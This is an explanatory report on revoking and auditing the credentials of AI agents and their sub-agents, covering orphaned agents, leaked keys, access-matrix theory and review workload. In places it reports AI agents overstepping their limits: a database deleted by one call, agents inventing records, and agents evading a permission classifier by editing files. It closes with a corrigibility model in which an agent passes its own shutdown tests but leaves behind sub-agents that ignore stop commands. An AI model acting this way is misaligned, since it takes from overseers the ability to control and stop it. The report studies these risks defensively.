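Making a child's access depend on its parent's heartbeats reduces availability, because if a network fault delays the heartbeats, the service refuses the child as if someone had revoked its access. Deochake reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01% under extreme packet loss, using measures such as several delivery routes and grace periods. However, a grace period also lets a stopped parent's children keep their access for longer. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting whether agents are running, makes a similar trade-off. It marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat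 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat.

A heartbeat shows that the parent is running and has its key, not that anyone still wants the work done. If the manager leaves the company and the report agent keeps running, its heartbeats will keep its sub-agents' credentials valid. An attacker who steals the signing key can also produce heartbeats indefinitely. Services must then be notified to stop trusting the key, which brings back the delivery problem. Deochake proposes keeping the key in protected hardware, but that would not help if nobody remembers to stop the parent.

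### Limiting the number of uses

Software can do a lot in even a short delay between the revocation of a credential and the moment it stops working, so *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, March 2026) measures that delay in actions. If an agent performs v operations per second and its credential keeps working for T seconds after revocation, it can perform vT unauthorised operations. In one minute, a person who makes one request per second could make 60, while a system that makes 10,000 per second could make 600,000.

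Parakhin proposes a credential that allows a fixed number of operations, n. After n operations, the agent must ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if someone has revoked the grant. An agent that has used k operations when someone revokes the grant has n − k left, so it can perform at most n more, however fast it works.

In the main simulation, one agent synchronises sales records at 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The issuer revokes the agent's credential at the start.

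| Method | Setting | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed notice | Takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Limited lifetime | 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Periodic check with the issuer | Every 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Limited uses | 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

All ten runs gave exactly these results because nothing in the scenario was random. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, and the 120-fold difference between the lifetime and the use limit comes from the chosen settings. The calculation for periodic checks assumes a network delay of one tick, but the scenario sets it to five, which would give an upper limit of 2,800.

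Other methods allowed fewer unauthorised operations than use limits in the other two scenarios. In a payment system with ten slower agents and three levels of delegation, pushed notices allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations, lifetimes 29.9, use limits 32.3 and periodic checks 35.3. Lifetimes did well partly because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left at revocation. In the last scenario, agents suddenly sped up and the system revoked their access automatically. Periodic checks allowed 10.8 operations, use limits 16.0, pushed notices 108 and lifetimes about 2,951, but no token could expire because each lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300.

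Parakhin recommends against time-limited credentials for any agent that performs more than about ten operations per second. A single agent that consults a language model before every action is usually much slower. The CAPMAS prototype needed about 11 seconds per request, so at that speed a token with a minute left would allow only five or six requests. The recommendation makes more sense for an agent that writes a script to make thousands of calls, or for hundreds of sub-agents that share a permission.

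A smaller limit also makes the agent contact the issuer more often, for 10% of its operations when n is 10 compared with 2% when n is 50. Someone must also keep a single count for all the sub-agents that share a credential, or the duplicated-budget problem returns.

The limit treats all operations alike, although PocketOS lost its production database after a single call. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could use its remaining operations to do as much damage as possible, and that revocation does not remove information the agent has already read.

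A use limit without an expiry date can also leave access behind. If the costs agent finishes the quarterly report with 12 uses left on its accounting key, the key will still allow 12 requests years later. The key therefore needs both a use limit and an expiry date, and should stop working when it reaches either one.

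## Accounts and agents that no longer have an owner

Revocation starts only when somebody decides that access should end. If the manager who ordered the quarterly report leaves the company, there may be nobody left who knows why the accounting key exists. Nobody will then start the revocation, even though software could complete it in seconds.

### How accounts lose their owners

Accounts and agents usually lose their owners through ordinary events. An employee who built an agent resigns, or moves to another department and forgets about it. A product trial ends, but nobody deletes the key that let the product read customer records. A company changes its accounting supplier, and the old supplier's service account stays on the database because the person who manages suppliers does not manage databases. Agents can also create accounts, like the "backup" account in an earlier example. If the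 database records only the agent as the creator, there is no person to ask about the account once the agent is gone.

When an employee leaves, the company normally disables their login. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login gives access to many services, so this cuts off much of the employee's access at once. But it doesn't affect services and credentials that don't depend on that login.

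| What the employee leaves behind | What happens when the company disables their login |
| --- | --- |
| An open session at an outside service | It may last until it times out |
| A password at a service outside single sign-on | It keeps working |
| An API key | It keeps working if the service attaches keys to the organisation, and may stop if it attaches them to the user |
| An app's permission to read company files, which an administrator approved for everyone | It keeps working, because the permission belongs to the app |
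| A service account | It keeps working, and the former employee may remember the password |

Companies want some accounts to keep working after their owners leave. Payroll should not stop because the engineer who connected it to the bank has resigned. But this also lets a forgotten agent keep its access. Products outside single sign-on are common too. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 such products that contain AI in the environments it covers.

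The resulting build-up of accounts that nobody tracks is called service-account sprawl. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what it includes. GitGuardian sells software that finds exposed "secrets" (keys, passwords and similar credentials). Among customers of its governance product, 60.4% of the problems it flagged were secrets still in use after they were due for replacement, and 15.6% were duplicates. These are shares of flagged problems, so they do not show what proportion of all credentials is out of date.

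### Counts of dormant agents

The most detailed count of dormant agents comes from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not in 180 days. The company's press release, published by Hackread as *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), leads with the 60-day figure.

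The lower figure is the better guide to how many agents people have abandoned. An agent that produces a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so a 60-day test would class it as dormant for a third of the year. A 180-day test would not, but it would still class an agent that runs once a year as dormant for part of the year. Arrakis measured when agents last ran, which doesn't show whether they have owners. Its chief executive says that nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns it", but that is an opinion. The company's customers are also not a random sample of companies, and it has a product to sell them.

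The findings on access are more worrying than those on idleness. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or roughly 19% of all enabled agents, could still be started from outside the organisation through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. An outsider who finds such an address does not need to steal a credential, because the agent uses its own. Arrakis also found that 19% of agents, including active ones, had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired. Its finding that 70% of agents had a "sensitive" connection is less informative, because Arrakis counts connections to AI services as sensitive and most agents need one.

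Particle.news' *Orphaned AI Agents Create Hidden Access Risks in Enterprises* cites a similar figure from Token Security, another vendor, which reported that about two-thirds of "agentic chatbots" had gone unused since their creation but still had access. Particle.news gives no sample or method, so the figure does little to support the Arrakis count. The figure is plausible, though, because an employee can create a chatbot in a few minutes to try out a product and never return to it.

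The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published two surveys based on organisations' own reports. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by Strata, which sells identity software, describes a growing gap between companies' use of agents and their readiness to manage them. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the other. The Cloud Security Alliance says nearly half of the organisations in that survey reported an agent-related security incident, and many had no real-time inventory of their agents. Respondents probably know whether they have an inventory, but their answers about incidents are less reliable, because companies differ in what they count as an incident and those without an inventory may miss some. Companies without an inventory may also miss dormant agents, so a survey cannot replace a count of them.

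### Leaked keys that still work years later

Tests of leaked keys provide firmer evidence, because a researcher can simply check whether a key still works. The owners of these keys also have an unusually strong reason to withdraw them. GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and later retests keys that worked when it found them. GitGuardian gives these results by year:

| Year of the leak | Still working at the latest test |
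| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who withdraw a leaked key seem to do it early. Nearly a quarter of the 2025 keys had already stopped working, but the share of 2022 keys that still worked fell only from nearly 70% in January 2025 to just over 64% a year later. At that pace, half of the remaining keys would take about eight years to stop working.

GitGuardian benefits from alarming numbers, but testing whether a key works leaves little room for interpretation. Not every working key matters, though, and the company's own risk models class about 10% of working secrets as low-impact.

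*Keys on Doormats*, a university study by Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern on websites. A search of about 10 million sites found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including Amazon's cloud, Stripe and OpenAI. The keys had been public for 12 months on average. That average probably overstates how long a typical key stays exposed, because a search on one date is more likely to catch long exposures than short ones.

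The researchers then emailed the organisations responsible, advised them to remove and revoke the keys, and checked what happened. The starting totals differ partly because some services blocked the researchers' tests.

| Days after the first email | Keys still visible on websites | Keys still working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 | 706 | 865 |
| 172 | 1,019 | 660 |

Within two weeks, half of the keys had disappeared from the websites, but only 26% had stopped working. Removing a key from a page does not disable it, so anyone who copied it earlier can still use it. After almost six months, 56% of the keys still worked. The number visible on the websites had risen again, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental re-exposure.

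They suggest three reasons why owners removed keys without revoking them. Some owners may have thought removal was enough, some keys may have been harmless or out of use, and others may have had further uses that made them hard to replace. These organisations had received a warning that named the service and the page. The owner of an ordinary dormant account gets no such message, so its credentials are probably revoked even less often.

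Revoking credentials can work much better when someone other than the owner can do it. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to the certificates that identify websites, and about 2,600 of those certificates were still valid. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations and heard back from fewer than 10%. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and all of the affected certificates were revoked.

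### Why administrators leave unknown accounts alone

An administrator who finds an account called "svc-report-2" with no owner cannot see what would break if it were removed. Its credential may be in build systems, several code repositories, and the settings of other teams and suppliers. GitGuardian says many teams therefore choose to "do nothing", because that breaks nothing today.

Even a credential's owner may be wrong about how much access it gives. Demir and colleagues found a working GitHub key that belonged to a developer of firmware for radio transmitters used in drones and toys. The developer first said the key could only read public code, but then checked, found that it gave full access, and revoked it.

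Leaving an account alone can also look sensible in any single year. Suppose an unknown account has a 2% chance of supporting something important, in which case deleting it would cause a $100,000 outage. The expected cost of deletion is $2,000. If leaving the account in place carries a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 million break-in, the expected cost is $1,000 a year. Deletion is cheaper only if the account would otherwise remain for more than two years. The administrator is also more likely to delay because everyone will know who caused an outage, while a break-in may happen years later, when someone else has the job.

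If disabling the account first lets the administrator restore it within an hour and limit the damage to $5,000, the expected cost of trying falls to $100. This is why a careful removal procedure puts a reversible step before deletion.

### Removing one agent

Suppose the company replaces its reporting system and no longer needs the data agent. That agent uses a service account for the main database and a copy of the accounting key, which the costs agent also uses. An administrator could remove the data agent as follows.

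1. **Find its credentials.** In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid, recommends listing an agent's owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority and actual behaviour. The search has to go beyond code. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies arose only in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing problems.

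2. **Find what depends on them.** Database logs may show other programs using the service account. The accounting service's logs may show only the shared key, so the administrator also has to search for copies of it. The logs should cover at least three months, or they could miss the last quarterly run. At this stage, the administrator should also save a list of everything the agent delegated or created, because deletion may destroy it.

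3. **Disable the agent and its access.** The administrator first turns off webhooks and scheduled jobs that could restart the agent, then stops it and disables the service account. The accounting key needs more care. If the costs agent still has work to do, it should get a new key before anyone disables the old one.

4. **Wait.** The wait should include the next quarter-end, when any forgotten dependency is most likely to appear. A refused login then shows that something still relies on the account, or that somebody is trying to misuse it. A long wait costs little because the account cannot read anything in the meantime.

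5. **Delete.** The administrator deletes the account and the stored copies of its credentials, but keeps the logs. The old password and key should then fail a test login. Taking down the place where a key was stored is not enough. GitGuardian found cases in which companies had closed an exposed store of software images but the keys inside it still worked.

6. **Check what it had delegated.** The administrator goes through the saved list for sub-agents' tokens, database permissions the agent granted and accounts it created. Any of these may still work, and sub-agents may still be running.

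This is reasonable for one important agent but not for thousands of trivial ones. At two hours each, removing 1,000 agents would take a full-time employee about a year. To keep up, a company needs most access to end without anyone investigating it.

### Sponsors and expiry in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, a widely used system for managing accounts, has an Agent ID feature that gives agents their own identities. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* distinguishes between owners and sponsors. An owner handles the technical side. A sponsor answers for the agent's purpose, decides when to keep or retire it, and is responsible for reviews of its access. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor, and so must every blueprint, which is the template for creating agent identities. Owners are optional, and a program can be one.

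By default, the sponsor is the person who created the agent, according to Simform, a software company. This ties the agent to someone who may soon forget about it. If the sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, in the edition for its cloud service in China. The agent still has a contact, but that manager may not know what it does. As more people leave, senior managers could become sponsors of dozens of agents they have never heard of.

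A name in the register may also be out of date. Rencore, which sells software for overseeing Microsoft systems, includes a count of sponsors whose own accounts are disabled. This suggests that companies don't always reassign sponsorship promptly.

Expiry does more to solve the problem because it works even when the sponsor does nothing. A company can give an agent an "access package", a set of permissions that can have an end date. As the date approaches, the sponsor gets a notice and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor ignores the notice, Microsoft removes the access on the end date.

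The protection has gaps. The end date applies to the package, but Microsoft notes that agents also inherit some permissions from their blueprint. Somebody may have to remove those separately. A key from an outside accounting service is not part of the package either. Sponsors could also approve every extension out of habit.

Entra's rules also make it harder for a sponsor to disable an agent as a test. Sponsors can disable or delete an agent, but only owners can re-enable or restore it. Since owners are optional, an agent may have no owner to switch it back on. An administrator could then add one, but companies would do better to name an owner at the start.

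Microsoft recommends managing agents' lifecycles automatically, and some of its tools for this are recent. By June 2026, it had added workflows for replacing sponsors and was merging its register of agents into its Agent 365 product to give customers one place to manage "all agents". No register is likely to include every agent. NIST points out that agents running on employees' own computers make a central register hard to maintain. According to Simform, no role in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, is responsible by default for deleting abandoned agents.

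### What is binding and what is advice

Official bodies broadly agree that agents need separate identities and limited access, but so far they have published only advice or requests for comments.

| Measure | Latest version | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human sponsor in Entra Agent ID | Current product documentation | A condition of using the product, not a law |
| End date on an Entra access package | Current product documentation | The company's choice |
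| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Draft, February 2026 | None; it asks for comments |
| NIST project on agent identity | Still inviting comments in November 2026 | None; NIST plans a practical guide |
| Joint guidance from six national cyber agencies | 1 May 2026 | Advice |

NIST is less specific than Microsoft about who should be responsible. In an August post, it says an agent's identity should be bound to "the user or system" that operates it, so a company could follow that advice without naming a person. In the same post, NIST advises companies to manage credentials properly across the whole organisation, because agents may find orphaned ones. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, the account-management standard, as a possible way to revoke agent identities across systems. Their project will begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The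 NCCoE now reviews comments on a rolling basis, with no deadline, so companies have no fixed date for settled guidance.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), is final. According to TechInformed, the US National Security Agency calls it an information sheet, with a focus on critical infrastructure and defence. It lists accountability as one of five areas of risk. Companies are not required to follow the guidance, although laws or contracts may still require them to control access.

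Microsoft's sponsor rule is therefore the only requirement in the table that a company cannot decline, and it covers only agents with an Entra agent identity. If a developer gives an agent an ordinary API key, as with the costs agent, nobody has to name a sponsor for it.

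## Whether anyone can work out who has access to what

With a register of owners, a company knows whom to ask about an account, but not what the account can reach or what further access its agents could acquire. Finding out requires a method that can compute the answer, the records it depends on, and reviewers with enough time to check the result. A 1976 theorem limits what any method can compute, but in practice missing records and overloaded reviewers are the bigger obstacles.

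### The access matrix

Security researchers often describe access as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for each resource. Here is a small part of one for the quarterly report:

| | Sales tables | Expense records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report agent | | |
| Data agent | own, read | read |
| Sales agent | read | |

Anyone with a correct matrix can see who has access now by looking in the right cell. It is harder to work out what the matrix could become. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this using rules they called commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and then changes the matrix. It can add or delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or resource. For example, this command lets an owner share a table:

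```
command share_read(giver, receiver, table)
    if   own in (giver, table)
    then enter read into (receiver, table)
```

A starting matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. Owners can share what they own, so checking safety is useful only after the analyst removes trusted subjects. The analysis covers every possible order of commands, so nobody has to predict what a language model will do.

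### Why no method works for every set of rules

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof turns any Turing machine into a set of access rules:

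1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record what is in its cell. If the cell contains the symbol X, the subject has a right named X.
3. The subject under the head also has a right named after the machine's current state, such as q.
4. Each instruction becomes a command. Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, should write Y, move left and enter state p. The command checks for q and X, deletes both, gives that subject Y, and gives the subject on its left p.
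5. If the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject to extend the tape.

At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict whether a right will appear could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

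The proof assumes that commands can create subjects without limit. If no command can create anything, only finitely many matrices are possible, so a program could in principle check them all. But five agents, ten resources and three rights allow 2¹⁵⁰ matrices, or about 10⁴⁵. Harrison and colleagues showed that the worst cases probably take exponential time even with better methods.

Sandhu (1991) reports in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model* that the question remains undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it, even under the modest restrictions that commands never delete anything and check at most two rights. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects the main theorem. They also proved that no algorithm can always answer the narrower question a company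 would usually ask, which is whether a particular agent could ever gain a particular right to a particular resource.

### Rules that are simple enough to analyse

Despite the theorem, people may still be able to work out who has access to what in real systems. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would simply have to study restricted or individual cases. They compared it to a known result about grammars. No algorithm can decide for every possible grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not. The proof of the subset rule is an example of such a restricted result for access.

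The take-grant model is a more flexible example. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a response to the 1976 theorem. It represents access as a graph, with arrows for rights, and allows only four kinds of change:

- **Take:** an agent with a "take" right over something can copy any right it holds.
- **Grant:** an agent with a "grant" right over something can give it any right the agent holds.
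- **Create:** an agent can create a new agent or file and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** an agent can give up its own rights over something.

These rules can have surprising results. Suppose the report agent can grant rights to the data agent but cannot take any from it, and only the data agent can read expenses. Adapting an example from Snyder, the two agents can still move that access upwards:

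1. The report agent creates a shared folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. It gives the data agent a grant right over the folder.
3. The data agent grants the folder its right to read expenses.
4. The report agent takes that right from the folder.

A "folder with a right to read expenses" sounds odd, but a folder containing the accounting key is much the same thing.

When agents cooperate, the direction of a take or grant link doesn't matter. If the graph contains only agents, one of them can obtain a right if and only if a chain of these links, in either direction, connects it to an agent that already has the right. Two groups that start without a link between them stay separate however many agents are created, because rights move only along existing links and a new agent is linked only to its creator. A program can find the connected groups by following each link once, so the time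 it needs grows in proportion to the size of the graph. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives such a method. Files complicate the conditions because they cannot act, but the test still takes linear time.

The basic test assumes that every agent cooperates, which is cautious when an attacker might manipulate the agents. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which no original holder gives the right away, and a way to find the smallest number of agents needed to transfer a right. A company could use that number to judge whether one compromised agent would be enough.

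Take-grant is too simple for most companies, since its four rules have no expiry dates, budgets or approvals. Sandhu's *The Schematic Protection Model* (1988) proposed a compromise in which every subject has a fixed type and the rules state which types can create which others. Working out who has access to what becomes tractable if creation never runs in a circle. For example, if report agents can create data agents, data agents must not be able to create report agents, directly or through other types. According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, the systems covered by this result also forbid a child from having more rights than its parent.

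The agents in the quarterly report could meet the condition on creation, but a general-purpose agent that can start any other kind would not. A depth limit could help if agents at each level count as a separate type. Each level could then create only the next, so no chain of creation could lead back to an earlier type. This works only if agents cannot get around the limit.

### What a complete record must contain

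All these methods start from a correct matrix, which most companies lack. For example, a matrix built from delegation records would not include the costs agent's key.

A list of current permissions is also not enough to judge what agents have done. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that authorisation must hold across a whole workflow as well as at each access. In one example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. One agent divides up the work, another retrieves documents, and a third combines them. The retrieval agent can read the main documents but not a restricted memo about a possible liability. Even if the agent is allowed to read every document it retrieves, the analyst might not be entitled to see the combined result. Someone might also withdraw a permission halfway through, or the summary might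 appear complete without the memo.

The first four rows of the table follow Tallam's list of what investigators must be able to reconstruct. The last two are additions based on the accounting key and on the incidents in which agents found credentials or kept access after a revocation.

| Entry | Example | What a reviewer cannot tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who started the work, and what they could do at that time | The manager, who could read expenses on Tuesday | Whether the original request was legitimate |
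| Each delegation and its limits | The data agent let the sales agent read one table for 15 minutes | Whether an agent exceeded its authority |
| Each access, with the agent, resource, time and permission used | The sales agent read the sales table at 10:04 | Which grant allowed the access |
| Each combination of results | The writing agent combined sales and expense figures | Where restricted information ended up |
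| Credentials created or found outside the chain | The accounting key | What agents could reach without a delegation |
| Each withdrawal, and when services began to enforce it | The database refused the token from 10:20 | Whether old access still worked |

The record should preserve permissions as they were at the time of access. Otherwise, a reviewer who checks the live system in December may see that the manager cannot read expenses and wrongly conclude that the access in October was unauthorised.

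If a log records only the name of a shared account, nobody can tell from it which agent made each query. Suppose five agents share an account that made ten queries. Any of the five could have made each query, so the log is consistent with 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different histories. Timestamps and other logs may rule out most of these histories, but analyzing the same log more carefully will not. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running instance its own identifier, because identical sub-agents can't be told apart without one.

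Recording only the last agent's name is better but still leaves out whose authority it used. If the data agent works for both the manager and the head of personnel, the entry "data agent read salaries" could describe proper work for the head of personnel or misuse on the manager's behalf. Nested actors in a token would identify the agents further up the chain, but not what each was allowed to do.

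A detailed record can also be false. Tallam describes a business AI platform where users entered a workspace that was supposed to limit their access. When the step that applied the limit failed, the software still reported success. Users then worked without the limit, while the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken effect. Engineers fixed this by refusing entry whenever that step failed. It was one of three similar faults on the platform, none involving an attacker. They show that ordinary error handling can make an access record false, though three faults on one platform don't show how common the problem is.

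Agents should not write the access register. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file named after it. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. An invented entry in an access register could also mislead later agents. The gateway or service that carries out each action is a better source, although it can record only what passes through it.

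### Too much for a person to review

Even with a complete record of the tree of 781 agents and 2,343 credentials, one reviewer spending two minutes on each credential would need 78 hours, or about two working weeks. If the company ran a new tree of that size every day, it would need about ten full-time reviewers. Two minutes is optimistic, since a reviewer has to find out what each credential opens and whether its task is over.

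Reviewing credentials one at a time would also miss dangerous combinations. The 2,343 credentials form about 2.7 million pairs, which would take one person 44 years to review at the same speed. Most pairs pose no danger, but Tallam cites an attack that divides a request into steps that look harmless individually and together break a company's policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios.

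People also review less carefully as the volume of requests rises, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. Reviewers start to trust the automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills to notice mistakes. The approvals still look normal, so the company may not realise that the review has stopped working until something goes wrong.

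Even with more time, a reviewer may not be able to work out what happened. The reasons for a decision may be spread across several agents' conversations and handoffs, so no single log contains the whole explanation. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match the strategy the model follows. Reid and colleagues also point out that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions.

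They recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The company can measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, they are probably missing about 40% of errors of that kind. The company can also ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished workflow and check the reconstruction for accuracy. These tests seem more useful than counting approvals, since a reviewer could get a high count by approving everything.

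### Automated review and review by exception

Software can check 2,343 credentials in seconds, but the evidence for automated review is strongest when it applies fixed rules. One such system, PCAS, tracks how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another and blocks actions that break written rules. Tallam reports that it raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%, with no violations when the software enforced the rules independently of the model. This method suits a rule such as "no agent that has read salaries may send email" well, provided the system tracks both actions.

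The evidence is much weaker for ambiguous cases. Tallam cites an evaluation of Claude Code's permission system in which the classifier, a model that judges proposed actions, missed 81.0% of the problems in ambiguous scenarios. The test used difficult cases on purpose, so the miss rate in everyday work is probably lower. But 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier because the agent carried them out by editing files, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

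Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two independent reviewers.

Review by exception uses software to send only selected cases to a person. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies standing rules first and passes the remaining requests to an assistant, which can consult the user. Tallam reports that AITH, a protocol for delegating authority to agents, let agents proceed in 79.5% of cases, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a person. If the same share of the 2,343 credentials were referred, a person would review about 143, which would take less than five hours instead of 78.

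That is a large saving, but the figures do not show how many of the 79.5% should have gone to a person. If the software misses a problem, the reviewer never sees it. With the classifier's 81% miss rate, only 19 of 100 ambiguous problems would reach the reviewer.

Choosing the exceptions by fixed properties is safer than relying on a model's judgement. Reid and colleagues would let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and refer irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or external ones to people. For credentials, the exceptions could include any that can delete data, make payments, send information outside the company or create accounts. The company would also need to check a random sample of the rest. Under the AITH shares, software would approve about 1,863 credentials without human review. Reviewing 100 of them would take just over three hours. If the reviewer found no problems,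 the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% were faulty, which could still mean more than 50 bad credentials.

The company could reduce the work much further by reviewing types of agent instead of individual agents. If the 781 agents belonged to five types, each with three standard credentials, a person would make 15 decisions, which would take half an hour. Software could then check that every agent matched its type, and the same types could support the kind of analysis Sandhu proposed. A key created outside these rules, like the costs agent's, would still need its own review.

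## Whether untracked access could lead to loss of control

Credentials that nobody can account for raise a company's risk of theft, outages and lost data. Some researchers think that if agents are capable enough, a similar build-up of access could lead to a much worse outcome, which they call loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of the term, so they sorted published scenarios by how much harm occurs and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control causes permanent and extreme harm, such as human extinction. On this scale, the deletion of PocketOS's database was a deviation.

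### The premises of the argument

The argument that leftover access could lead to a catastrophe has at least five premises. Some are true only if the system has misaligned goals (ones that conflict with what its developers or users intend), while others could be true through error or neglect alone.

| Premise | Does it need misaligned goals? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Agents create sub-agents without a person approving each one | No, products work this way by design | Already true of common coding agents |
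| 2. Access grows faster than anyone removes it | No, neglect is enough | True of many long-lived keys, but not of tokens that expire |
| 3. Nobody has the whole picture | No, missing records are enough | Common in companies without an inventory of agents |
| 4. The system uses its access against its operators' wishes | Not for an accident, but a sustained effort needs such goals or a person directing it | Accidents and reckless shortcuts have happened |
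| 5. Nobody can withdraw the access in time | No, if the harm is quick or stopping costs too much | Delays are well documented, but lasting resistance is not |

Taken literally, premise 2 is often false. When credentials are issued at a steady rate, the number in use keeps growing only if some never expire. If 1% never expire and the rest last 30 days, the permanent ones will outnumber the temporary ones after about eight years. Whether the premise holds therefore depends mostly on a small share of badly managed credentials.

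Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Stix and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They consider it highly likely that society would eventually face such a trigger. Their argument is theoretical, though, and gives no probabilities. It makes an eventual failure seem likely without showing that the failure would be severe. People could also supply the harmful goal themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that someone might deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

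Multiplying the premises' probabilities can make the danger look too small. The figures here illustrate this and are not estimates of the real risk. If each premise had an even chance and all were independent, the result would be about 3%. But premise 1 is already true, and poor records are a common cause of premises 2, 3 and 5. If those three were either all true or all false, with an even chance of each, and premise 4 also had an even chance, the result would be 25%.

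The argument also assumes that the access reaches something important enough, though its supporters often leave this unstated. Even a million forgotten logins to expense reports would not cause a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether an agent works in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, before deciding what it may do.

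### Passing on the ability to be stopped

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a capable system as "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the failure, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. The last condition extends to sub-agents, so a corrigible agent may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

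They tested this condition in a simple model. The agent takes an action, somebody may or may not press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores how well it does its ordinary job, and another, U_S, rewards a proper shutdown. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, it gains by getting them to press it. A proposed remedy adds a correction, f, which makes the agent expect the same score either way:

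```
U = U_N            if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a)     if somebody presses it

f(a) = expected U_N if nobody presses − expected U_S if somebody presses
```

Here, a is the agent's first action. Suppose that action is to create a sub-agent, and that building in a stop control lowers ordinary performance by one point.

| | Sub-agent obeys a stop command | Sub-agent ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
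| U_N, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| U_S, if somebody presses it | 100 | 0 |
| Correction f | −1 | 100 |
| Final score U, in either case | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses the sub-agent that ignores stop commands. The correction fully compensates the agent for the failed shutdown, so the agent will not give up even one point to avoid that failure. The agent itself still shuts down when somebody presses the button, so it could pass every test of its own shutdown and still leave behind sub-agents that keep running.

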